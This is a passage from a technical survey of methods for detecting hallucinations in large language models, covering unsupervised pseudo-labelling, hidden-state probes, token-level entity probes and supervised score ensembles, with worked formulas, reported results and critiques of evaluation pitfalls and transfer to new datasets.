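The score assumes that most responses are truthful and lie close to the average, while hallucinated ones lie farther away. According to Du and colleagues, the direction of greatest variation will then point towards the hallucinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as an assumption that hallucinated responses have larger variance.

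Whether this score identifies hallucinations depends on how common they are. Suppose that, along one direction, eight truthful responses lie at −1 and two hallucinated ones at 4. The average is 0, and the squared distances from it are 1 and 16, so the hallucinations score higher. If half the responses were hallucinated, the same gap would place the groups at −2.5 and 2.5, and their scores would be equal. If eight of the ten were hallucinated, the two truthful responses would score higher, and the pseudo-labels would be reversed. The direction could also reflect topic or answer length, an objection that applies to CCS as well.

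On TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786, close to the 0.810 of a classifier trained on true labels and well above the 0.622 that Du and colleagues measured for semantic entropy. But the researchers used 100 labelled questions from the same dataset to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. They could also have used these labels to detect a reversed score.

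*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes **MIND**, which uses Wikipedia to label a model's sentences. MIND cuts an article off just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and has the model continue it. If the continuation starts with the right entity, MIND labels it "not hallucinated". If the entity does not appear in the first sentence, MIND labels it "hallucinated". A small neural network then learns to predict the label from the last token's hidden state in the final layer, so the finished detector does not consult Wikipedia.

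Su and colleagues tested MIND on sentences that six models had generated and people had checked. Its correlation with the human labels was between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT. MIND took about 3% as long as generating the response, while SelfCheckGPT took ten times as long. However, each model needs its own detector. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.24 when the detector was trained on text from another model, OPT.

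The later *OpenHalDet* trains MIND's classifier on true labels because MIND's original labelling procedure doesn't suit *OpenHalDet*'s other tasks. The scores it reports for MIND therefore measure the performance of the classifier but not the quality of the pseudo-labels.

**Semantic entropy probes** predict how much a model's sampled answers would disagree. For each training question, Kossen and colleagues generate one answer and save a hidden state, then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. They divide the entropies into "high" and "low" at the point that keeps the values in each group closest to that group's average. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the cut would fall between 0.3 and 1.5. They then train a linear classifier to predict the group from the hidden state, so new questions require no extra samples.

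To check that the probes were detecting uncertainty, the researchers trained one on TriviaQA questions without their supporting passages and then added the passages. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and the average entropy of its answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell.

The probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on true labels when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On unfamiliar tasks, they did better by an average of 2 to 11 percentage points of AUROC, depending on the model and answer length. They did not match full semantic entropy.

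### How errors in the pseudo-labels spread

The damage from wrong pseudo-labels depends on whether they are random. Suppose the automatic signal mislabels a random 20% of correct responses and a random 20% of hallucinated ones. A response whose true probability of being hallucinated is $p$ then gets the label "hallucinated" with probability

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p$$

This still rises with $p$, so a classifier with enough data could rank the responses as well as one trained on true labels. Its scores would be badly calibrated because they would range only from 0.2 to 0.8.

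Systematic labeling errors are worse, because the classifier learns to reproduce them. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero, so a semantic entropy probe learns to treat the hidden states behind that answer as safe, and more training data reinforces this. Questions with several right answers cause the opposite error. In MIND, if an article reads "She moved to Boston" and the model continues "She moved to" with "Massachusetts", the sentence is true but is labeled "hallucinated" unless Boston appears later in the sentence.

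A classifier can also predict its pseudo-labels from irrelevant features. Kossen and colleagues' probes did suspiciously well on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, even when they used the early layers of Llama 2 7B. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned to recognise yes-or-no questions, which have low entropy because they allow few answers.

Asking a model to write false answers avoids the labelling mistakes that come from using uncertainty to identify errors, but it can make the training examples unrealistic. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, prompt a strong model such as GPT-4o for one truthful and one false answer to each question. Their detector compares a new response's hidden state with those of the truthful and false answers, using a distance that accounts for the spread of each group. Its accuracy depends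 on the invented errors resembling the ones a model makes unprompted. Kadotani and colleagues' blanking test gives some reason to doubt that they do, since GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely reproduced the false phrases it had written on request.

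## Training a detector on labelled responses

A detector trained on labelled responses can learn from actual errors instead of using disagreement or uncertainty as a proxy. Much of this work builds on SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They point out that a model generating one token at a time can commit itself to a falsehood. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest". GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. Azaria and Mitchell expected the hidden state at the end of such a sentence to contain information about the error.

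To test this, they built a set of 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by inserting a value from another row, such as 34. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. They then ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict from one of the model's hidden states whether the statement was true. They used five topics for training and the sixth for testing, so that the network could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

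About half of the statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. SAPLMA averaged 71% with OPT 6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B when using the best layer. Asking OPT whether a statement was true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave 54%.

SAPLMA did less well on 245 sentences that OPT itself had generated. Its accuracy was at most 64%, although its AUROC reached 0.76. Part of the problem was the threshold, since the network classified about 70% of the sentences as true when only 49% were. Using some of the sentences to choose a better threshold raised accuracy to 71%.

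Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced these results but objected that many of the false statements were ones a model would hardly ever write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They had OPT and Llama 2 answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. SAPLMA networks trained and tested on these answers averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the model and layer. This test is unusually hard because a probe gains nothing from recognising difficult questions. In ordinary use, recognising them would help, because a model gets some questions wrong nearly every time.

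### The procedure

Current probes are often simpler than SAPLMA's network. A developer can build one as follows:

1. **Collect responses.** Run the target model on questions like those it will get in use, with the same prompt and sampling settings.
2. **Label them.** Compare each response with a reference, and mark it 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct.
3. **Extract features.** Pass each question and response through the model and save the hidden states. The model's own weights do not change.
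4. **Choose a layer and a token position.** *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes two common positions: just before the answer begins, and the second-to-last token once the answer is complete. Middle layers often work best, but the best one varies by model and dataset.
5. **Fit a classifier.** Logistic regression finds a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that turn a hidden state $h$ into a probability of hallucination.
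6. **Validate it.** Measure its performance on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The formula in step 5 is

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With a hidden state of only two numbers, $h=(2,-1)$, and with $w=(0.8,0.5)$ and $b=-0.3$, the sum is $1.6-0.5-0.3=0.8$, and the probability is $\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.69$.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, which makes overfitting easy. If a model has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and the developer has 1,000 labelled responses, some choice of $w$ will almost certainly fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Regularisation counters this by penalising large weights. Training minimises

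$$\sum_i \ell(y_i,p_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \ell(y,p)=-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of response $i$. The cross-entropy $\ell$ is large when the classifier is confident and wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer chooses $\lambda$ using data set aside for the purpose.

### The mean shift

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked whether anything more elaborate than this is needed. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. All three datasets contain prewritten right and wrong answers, so the models read the answers rather than writing them.

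Each hidden state is a point in a space with roughly 4,000 dimensions. The correct answers form one cloud of points, with centre $\mu_0$, and the hallucinated answers form another, with centre $\mu_1$. The mean shift is the vector $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$. The clouds have similar shapes and overlap heavily, so one is roughly the other shifted a short distance along $\delta$. The simplest detector measures how far along $\delta$ a new point lies.

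Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the results were as follows:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the mean shift only | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| All directions, regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The other directions are useless by themselves, but they raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 because they can cancel noise. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a correct answer, plus some random noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The mean shift then lies entirely along the first number, which separates the classes imperfectly. The second contains no information about the class, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise and separates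 the classes perfectly. Linear discriminant analysis makes this kind of correction explicitly, and a version suited to high-dimensional data reached an AUROC of 0.920.

The figure of 0.499 is weaker evidence that the signal is simple than it looks, because removing the mean shift gives the two clouds the same centre, so a linear classifier can barely separate them. Better evidence is that a neural network with 256 hidden units had an AUROC within 0.002 of that of regularised logistic regression in all nine cases. Lee and colleagues also tested 25 models of different sizes. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.865 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.979 for one with 70 billion.

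None of these figures can be assumed to hold for answers that a model writes freely. In a pilot with 817 TruthfulQA examples, a probe on prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.943. When the researchers applied the mean shift from the prepared answers to answers that Qwen had generated, the AUROC fell to 0.477, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on generated answers could still detect errors by finding a different direction, so a developer should train on the model's own responses instead of a ready-made set of true and false statements.

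The direction found in prepared answers might also reflect style, since people or programs wrote the wrong answers on purpose. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence against this. Qwen chose fewer truthful answers on TruthfulQA when they pushed its hidden states along the direction, and more when they removed the direction.

### Flagging tokens and entities in long responses

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to locate errors within long responses by scoring each token as the model writes it. The probes target entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text.

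The researchers prompted models for long, detailed answers on many subjects, including biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, found the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. Each token received the label of the entity it belonged to, and tokens outside any entity counted as correct.

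The probe applies the logistic formula to each token's hidden state, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Labels for whole entities are too coarse to train each token separately, however. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, but all the tokens carry the label "hallucinated". The loss therefore combines a term for tokens with a term for entities:

$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

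Here $s$ is an entity, and the weight $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for the rest. During training, $\omega$ gradually increases from 0 to 1. By the end, the probe needs to give a high score to only one token of a hallucinated entity, but low scores to all the tokens of a supported one.

A stronger version of the detector adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the language model. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains general factual prompts, and HealthBench contains medical prompts held out of training.

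| Dataset | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 | 0.706 |
| HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.604 | 0.645 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| MATH (reasoning) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. In an answer with 40 entities, four of them fabricated, it would catch about three and also flag three or four supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. When they used the probe to stop Llama from answering doubtful questions, they lost about half of the correct answers in order to reduce hallucinations meaningfully. The probe can also miss false relationships between real entities, such as a false claim that one real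 company bought another.

Another drawback of adapters is that they change the model's output. A penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities largely solved this. With a suitable penalty, Llama 3.1 8B kept its general ability and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.890.

The reported AUROCs depend on knowing where each entity begins and ends, which a live system has to detect. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to predict whether a token belongs to the same entity as the previous token, and another to predict whether the completed entity is hallucinated. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) instead trains classifiers to label each token as safe, the beginning of a hallucinated passage, or its continuation.

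Researchers disagree about whether a linear probe is enough for this task. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.953 for a neural network on LongFact, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. This result would contradict Lee and colleagues' finding only if it also held for prepared answers. It is also doubtful, because the paper's results table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy to four decimal places, so at least one column is probably wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the difference was much smaller, with a recall of 0.702 for the network and 0.689 for the linear probe.

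### Predicting an error before the answer exists

A probe can also predict the risk of error from the question alone. If the predicted risk is high, the application can search for evidence, use a stronger model or decline to answer, without first generating a response it won't use.

In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) argue that binary labels suit this task badly. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, the true risk of a wrong answer is 0.4, but a label based on one sampled answer will be either 0 or 1. They therefore sample ten answers per question and use the share of wrong ones as the training target, which the cross-entropy formula accepts without modification.

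They also let the probe learn which tokens of the question matter. It has an extra vector $q$, and it combines the hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of the question's tokens into a weighted average:

$$\hat h=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j h_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q\cdot h_k}}$$

Logistic regression then predicts the risk from $\hat h$. The researchers tested this on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the models gives these AUROCs:

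| Detector | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question length | 0.538 | 0.520 | 0.529 |
| Linear probe, before the answer | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.577 |
| Attention probe, before the answer | 0.780 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| Attention probe, after the answer | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.715 |

Both attention probes in the table use fractional targets. When the probe ran before the answer was generated, these targets beat single labels in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset and made no difference in the other two. Running the probe after the answer helped most on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. The attention probes may have beaten the linear probe for more than one reason, because the linear probe used a plain average of hidden states from the last layer, which is often not the best layer to use.

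Like semantic entropy, a score from the question alone can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Trained detectors that read only text

Supervised detection is possible even for closed models, because a separate detector can process the text they produce. Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well when applied to text by a different model, with AUROC usually falling by only 0.02 to 0.04. The signal therefore can't depend entirely on the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

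In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for mathematical solutions, where an error is often a faulty step instead of an invented name. They fine-tuned versions of the open model Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to read a question and its solution and score every token. The detector writes no explanation, so it is much faster than an LLM grader that reasons about each step.

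Four other models created the training labels by marking faulty passages in GPT-4o mini's solutions. GPT-5 and o3 marked the test solutions. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for tokens in faulty solutions to problems from Math-500. The last column gives the share of tokens in correct solutions that were left unflagged.

| Model | F1 on faulty solutions | Unflagged in correct solutions |
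|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, before training | 9.9% | 98.9% |
| Trained detector, 0.6B | 63.6% | 94.8% |
| Trained detector, 8B | 64.6% | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | 55.1% | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.4% | 99.9% |

On this benchmark, the larger detector's main advantage was raising fewer false alarms. But the test leaves out solutions whose final answer was wrong if the labelling models marked no passage in them as faulty. These may contain the hardest errors to find, so performance on all faulty solutions could well be lower.

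HalluCounter, the text-only classifier by Urlana and colleagues, needs several responses to each question. An entailment model compares every response with the question and with the other responses. Each of these two kinds of comparison gives an entailment, a neutral and a contradiction score, so every response has six scores. A classifier trained on labelled responses uses these scores, and in some versions the text as well, to classify each response. A majority vote then determines whether the language model tends to hallucinate on that question.

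With ten responses per question, the method's AUROC on *Jeopardy!* questions ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B's answers to 0.88 for Llama 3 8B's. On a mixture of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.76. Three responses worked about as well as ten. Training on labels can set how much weight the method gives a contradiction, but the method still relies on consistency, so it is still weak at detecting errors that recur across responses.

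### How training goes wrong

Splitting answers at random can put the same question in both the training and test sets. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each question and randomly assigns 80% of all the answers to the training set. A question that the model always gets wrong will then have about eight answers in the training set and two in the test set. The probe can label those two correctly by associating the question with its training label, without having learned anything about errors in general. Keeping all the answers to a question and its paraphrases in the same set prevents this.

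Prepared datasets have a similar problem, because they may list several versions of the same right or wrong answer. Lee and colleagues used 4,135 TruthfulQA answers, although the dataset has 817 questions. They describe their splits as stratified, meaning each has the same proportion of hallucinations. Stratification alone does not keep all answers to a question in the same split, so near-duplicates across splits could have raised the score of 0.952.

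**Automatic labels are sometimes wrong.** Urlana and colleagues had people label 500 responses and found that string matching gave the same label 69.4% of the time, compared with about 90% for three LLM graders. Combining graders can help if the better ones get more weight. When Min and colleagues weighted their four labelling models equally, the combined labels had an F1 of 60%. Learning the weights from a small set of more reliable labels raised it to 78%.

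Labelling errors also distort a detector's test scores. Obeso and colleagues checked their labelling method on text with known errors inserted. The method caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If the same rates applied to ordinary responses in which 20% of entities were hallucinated, about 44% of the entities labelled "hallucinated" would actually be correct. A detector that was always right would then have an AUROC of only about 0.75 against those labels. The probe scored 0.905 on LongFact, which suggests that either the labels were more accurate on ordinary responses or the probe had learned to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes.

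A probe may learn response length, which can predict labels well on its own, as the ROUGE-L tests showed. In Lee and colleagues' data, length alone had an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval-Dialogue and 0.511 on FaithDial, far below the probes' scores. Removing the effect of length from the data changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.003. Answers that a model writes freely need a separate check, because researchers don't control their length.

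Choosing a probe's layer by its score on the test data makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose the probes on 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and the test set has 100 correct and 100 hallucinated responses. If the random errors in the 32 measurements were independent, the best layer would appear to score about 0.82. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real inflation is smaller. SAPLMA's averages of 71% and 83% have this flaw because they come from whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics. For OPT, a different layer was best on sentences the model had written.

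Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the layers within the training data, then averaging the predictions of probes on the top five. The averaged predictions reached an AUROC of 0.954, slightly above the 0.952 from the best single layer chosen with hindsight. A developer who doesn't want to search can use the middle layer, which scored 0.941 in the same tests, compared with 0.918 for the last layer.

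## How many labels are needed, and what happens on new questions

Researchers often train probes on thousands of labelled responses, then test them on questions from the same dataset. A developer with a new application may have only a hundred labels and little idea of what users will ask.

### A few hundred labels for short answers

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal feature using the same responses, the same labels and, by default, the same kind of linear probe. They tested five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets, which covered short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They used about 1,000 responses per model from each dataset, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

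Some features are raw, such as the hidden state of the last token. Others summarise the model's internal activity in fewer numbers. The lookback ratio is calculated for each attention head as

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{input}}}{A_{\text{input}}+A_{\text{answer}}}$$

where $A_{\text{input}}$ is the head's average attention to a token of the prompt and $A_{\text{answer}}$ its average attention to a token of the answer so far. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. "Internal variance" has only three numbers. One measures how far the hidden states of different layers point in different directions, another applies EigenScore's log-determinant to the layers of a single answer, and the third is the average token entropy.

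Simple features did best when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The average hidden state had a mean AUROC of 0.828, the lookback ratio 0.824 and the last hidden state 0.819. Concatenating the hidden states of all layers gave 0.809, and internal variance 0.756.

The researchers varied the number of training labels for probes on one model, Qwen3 8B. Performance became useful at around 128 to 256 labelled responses, and further labels brought only modest gains. Probes for longer texts may need more labels. When Srey and colleagues trained a probe on individual claims from biographies written by Qwen, its AUROC on other claims from the same set was 0.648 with 64 labels, 0.724 with 128 and 0.782 with 256, and it was still rising at 256, the largest number they tried.

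The source of the labels also affected how well the probes worked. For three short-answer datasets, the researchers trained probes on labels from ROUGE, from AlignScore (a model that scores whether two texts are factually consistent) and from an LLM grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The grader's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC. A person also checked 100 responses from each dataset and agreed with ROUGE-L on 85% for TriviaQA, 95% for PopQA and only 55% for the science questions in SciQ. The same person agreed with the grader on 94% to 98%. The grader also supplied the test labels, which favours probes that learned its mistakes, but the high agreement with the human check means it made few.

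The prompt can also affect how well a probe works. On two multiple-choice datasets, probes generally did worst when the model had to write one sentence of reasoning before its answer, even though its answers were no less accurate. Srey and colleagues recommend asking for direct answers by default.

### New datasets and new formats

The same study tested the probes on datasets they had not been trained on. In the table below, the "same format" column includes training on TriviaQA and testing on SciQ, and the last column includes training on TriviaQA and testing on multiple-choice questions. The first column averages five models and the other two cover only Qwen3 8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

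| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New dataset, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |

The best probes worked almost as well on a new set of similar questions, but lost most of their usefulness on a new format. The lookback ratio went from nearly the best feature to nearly useless, perhaps because the balance of attention depends on the prompt's length and structure.

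Srey and colleagues conclude that structured features, such as internal variance and the highest token probabilities, are more robust than raw ones. Of these two, only internal variance is clearly more robust. The token probabilities lost more performance than the hidden states when the format stayed the same, and scored below the average hidden state when it changed.

The log-determinant alone appeared to work better on new formats (AUROC 0.661) than within a dataset (0.529). A probe with a single input mainly has to learn whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, and the researchers found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite directions. They attribute the apparent improvement to this instability.

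More complex probes also transferred worse. When trained on 128 labelled biography claims, a small neural network scored slightly higher than a linear probe on claims from the same set (0.737 against 0.724) but lower on eight other sets (0.572 against 0.608).

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) had already found that error detectors trained on one dataset generalised poorly to others. Detectors can generalise poorly even when the datasets share a task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents, and tested them on HaluEval. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, depending on the model that supplied the hidden states. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower scores on dialogue, but it does contain summaries.

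A detector can still rank responses well on new questions but misestimate how many are hallucinated. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rates of their training data. For example, a model trained on PsiloQA predicted far too many hallucinations on question-answering sets where they were rare. The same score can mean a much lower probability when hallucinations are less common. If half of the training responses were hallucinated, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 in the training data. If the rate falls to 10% in use and nothing else changes, those odds are divided by nine, so the true probability is about 31%.

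### From benchmark questions to open-ended answers

Srey and colleagues' hardest test used long answers about 500 people, places, works and events. Three models wrote up to 512 tokens about each one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 Mini labelled each claim right or wrong. One group of probes was trained only on the seven benchmarks, with about 7,000 labelled responses per model, and another on 256 claims from the first set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over the other eight sets, which include a second set of biographies. The standard errors are about 0.01.

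| Detector | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy, no labels | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples, no labels | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore, five samples, no labels | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |
| Last hidden state, 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last hidden state, benchmark labels | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, benchmark labels | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
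| Average of three benchmark probes | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |

The researchers describe the better benchmark probes as competitive with sampling, and the probes take less compute because they need only one answer. But average token entropy also needs only one answer, and it did about as well without any labels. Thousands of benchmark labels seem to offer little to a developer whose application differs this much from the benchmarks.

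Labels from the target domain helped much more, but only within that domain. The Qwen probe that scored 0.782 on the first set of biographies scored 0.647 on the second set, which had a nearly identical prompt, and 0.573 on historical events.

The labelling method may explain part of that fall. GPT-5.4 Mini had reference evidence for the first set of biographies but not for the other eight sets, so the results on those eight measure agreement with a grader working from memory. It counted 33% of Qwen's claims as correct in the first set of biographies and 67% in the second. Gemini had done well on short answers, but it labelled every claim in a sample about books as true, so the researchers did not use it to label the claims.

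### Using labels to combine unsupervised scores

Labels can also teach a classifier how much to trust existing unsupervised scores. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard tested this approach, which works even with closed models:

1. Generate an answer and ten more samples for each question.
2. Compute a set of confidence scores between 0 and 1. For short answers there are nearly twenty, including semantic entropy, agreement between samples, token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence.
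3. Label the original answers by comparing them with references, or by running the code if the answer is a program.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the scores.
5. For a new question, compute the same scores and apply the classifier, with no reference.

The simplest classifier is a weighted average. If agreement between samples is 0.8, the minimum token probability 0.4 and P(True) 0.9, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.70. The researchers also tried logistic regression and two methods built from decision trees (random forests and gradient boosting). A tree can learn rules that a weighted average can't express, such as counting agreement only when P(True) is also high.

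The experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on nine datasets covering mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, programming and long answers. Merging the two programming datasets left 32 pairs of model and task. Each pair was tested on 25 random splits of the data, with 70% used for training. The best combination of scores beat the best single score in 30 of the 32 pairs.

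The gains were mostly small. This table gives the difference in AUROC across the four models, calculated from the paper's results:

| Task | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath (mathematics) | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| OpenR1-Math (mathematics) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.00 | 0.04 |
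| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rivers (long answers) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mushrooms (long answers) | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In 19 of the 32 cases, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.03, or one to three more correctly ordered pairs in every 100.

The researchers chose the best single score using the test data, which a developer couldn't do, so this comparison favours the baseline. But they also used the test data to choose the best combination from four classifiers. A developer who chose logistic regression in advance would still have done well, beating the best single score in 25 cases, tying in five and losing in two, based on the paper's figures to two decimal places.

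About 100 labels were often enough to see a gain on short answers. The weighted average usually levelled off at 100 to 200 labels and logistic regression at 200 to 300, while random forests kept improving for longer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) also found that combinations could beat the best single method with 100 labelled samples if the scores were first put on a common scale. The figure of 100 can't be applied to long answers, because the smallest training sets there contained roughly 270 claims for mushrooms and 1,600 for rivers. A random sample may also contain few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 labelled answers would include only about seven hallucinations.

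The researchers point out that choosing a single score already requires labels, and the same labels can train a combination. Labels also make the output easier to interpret. On SimpleQA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 31% of the time, the weighted average and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for logistic regression. A weighted average of overconfident scores is still overconfident, whereas logistic regression can shift the whole scale. It could do the same for a single score, so the better calibration comes more from having labels than from combining scores.

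For short answers, combining text-only scores beat the best single one in 19 of 20 cases. Combining only scores computed from the token probabilities of a single answer helped in 11 of 20, probably because those scores all measure nearly the same thing.

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, report a much larger gain, but on weaker evidence. They trained a classifier on 31 signals from Mistral 7B's answers to seven datasets. On the pooled data, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. When they trained and tested it within single datasets, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.75. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 27% in one dataset to 85% in another. Given the dataset sizes and hallucination rates in the paper, a detector that only recognised the dataset and output its hallucination rate would score about 0.78. Much of the pooled result could therefore come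 from telling datasets apart. The labels are also doubtful, since they depend on whether an answer's embedding is close enough to the reference answer's.

### Do combined scores travel better?

Chauhan and colleagues also trained their classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, for example training on HotpotQA and testing on SimpleQA. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the target dataset.

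Combinations seem to do much better on new questions than hidden-state probes, whose performance collapses on new formats. A plausible reason is that hidden-state probes can learn irrelevant features of the training questions, such as topic or format, whereas a combination's classifier only has to learn how to weight about twenty inputs, each designed to measure confidence. High agreement between samples, for example, is likely to indicate a correct answer in both chemistry and history.

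That explanation is a hypothesis, because neither study isolates it. Chauhan and colleagues tested transfer between similar datasets, such as two sets of mathematics problems or two sets of long answers written from the same prompt. Hidden-state probes also did well when the datasets were that similar. Neither study tested combined scores on a move from factual questions to mathematics, or from one language model to another. A fair test would be to train both kinds of detector on the same labelled responses from an open model, then try them on the same unfamiliar tasks.

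The indirect evidence is mixed. Internal variance has only three inputs and transferred well to new formats, which fits the hypothesis. But the ten highest token probabilities are also a small set of confidence measures, and they transferred poorly. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models across English and Arabic and across Arabic datasets, and found that hidden states transferred better than any other group of features. The size of the shift and the choice of model may matter as much as the type of feature.

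### Moving a detector to another model

A new language model poses a different problem, because its hidden states use different coordinates. The 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th number in another's, and the two hidden states may not even contain the same number of values.

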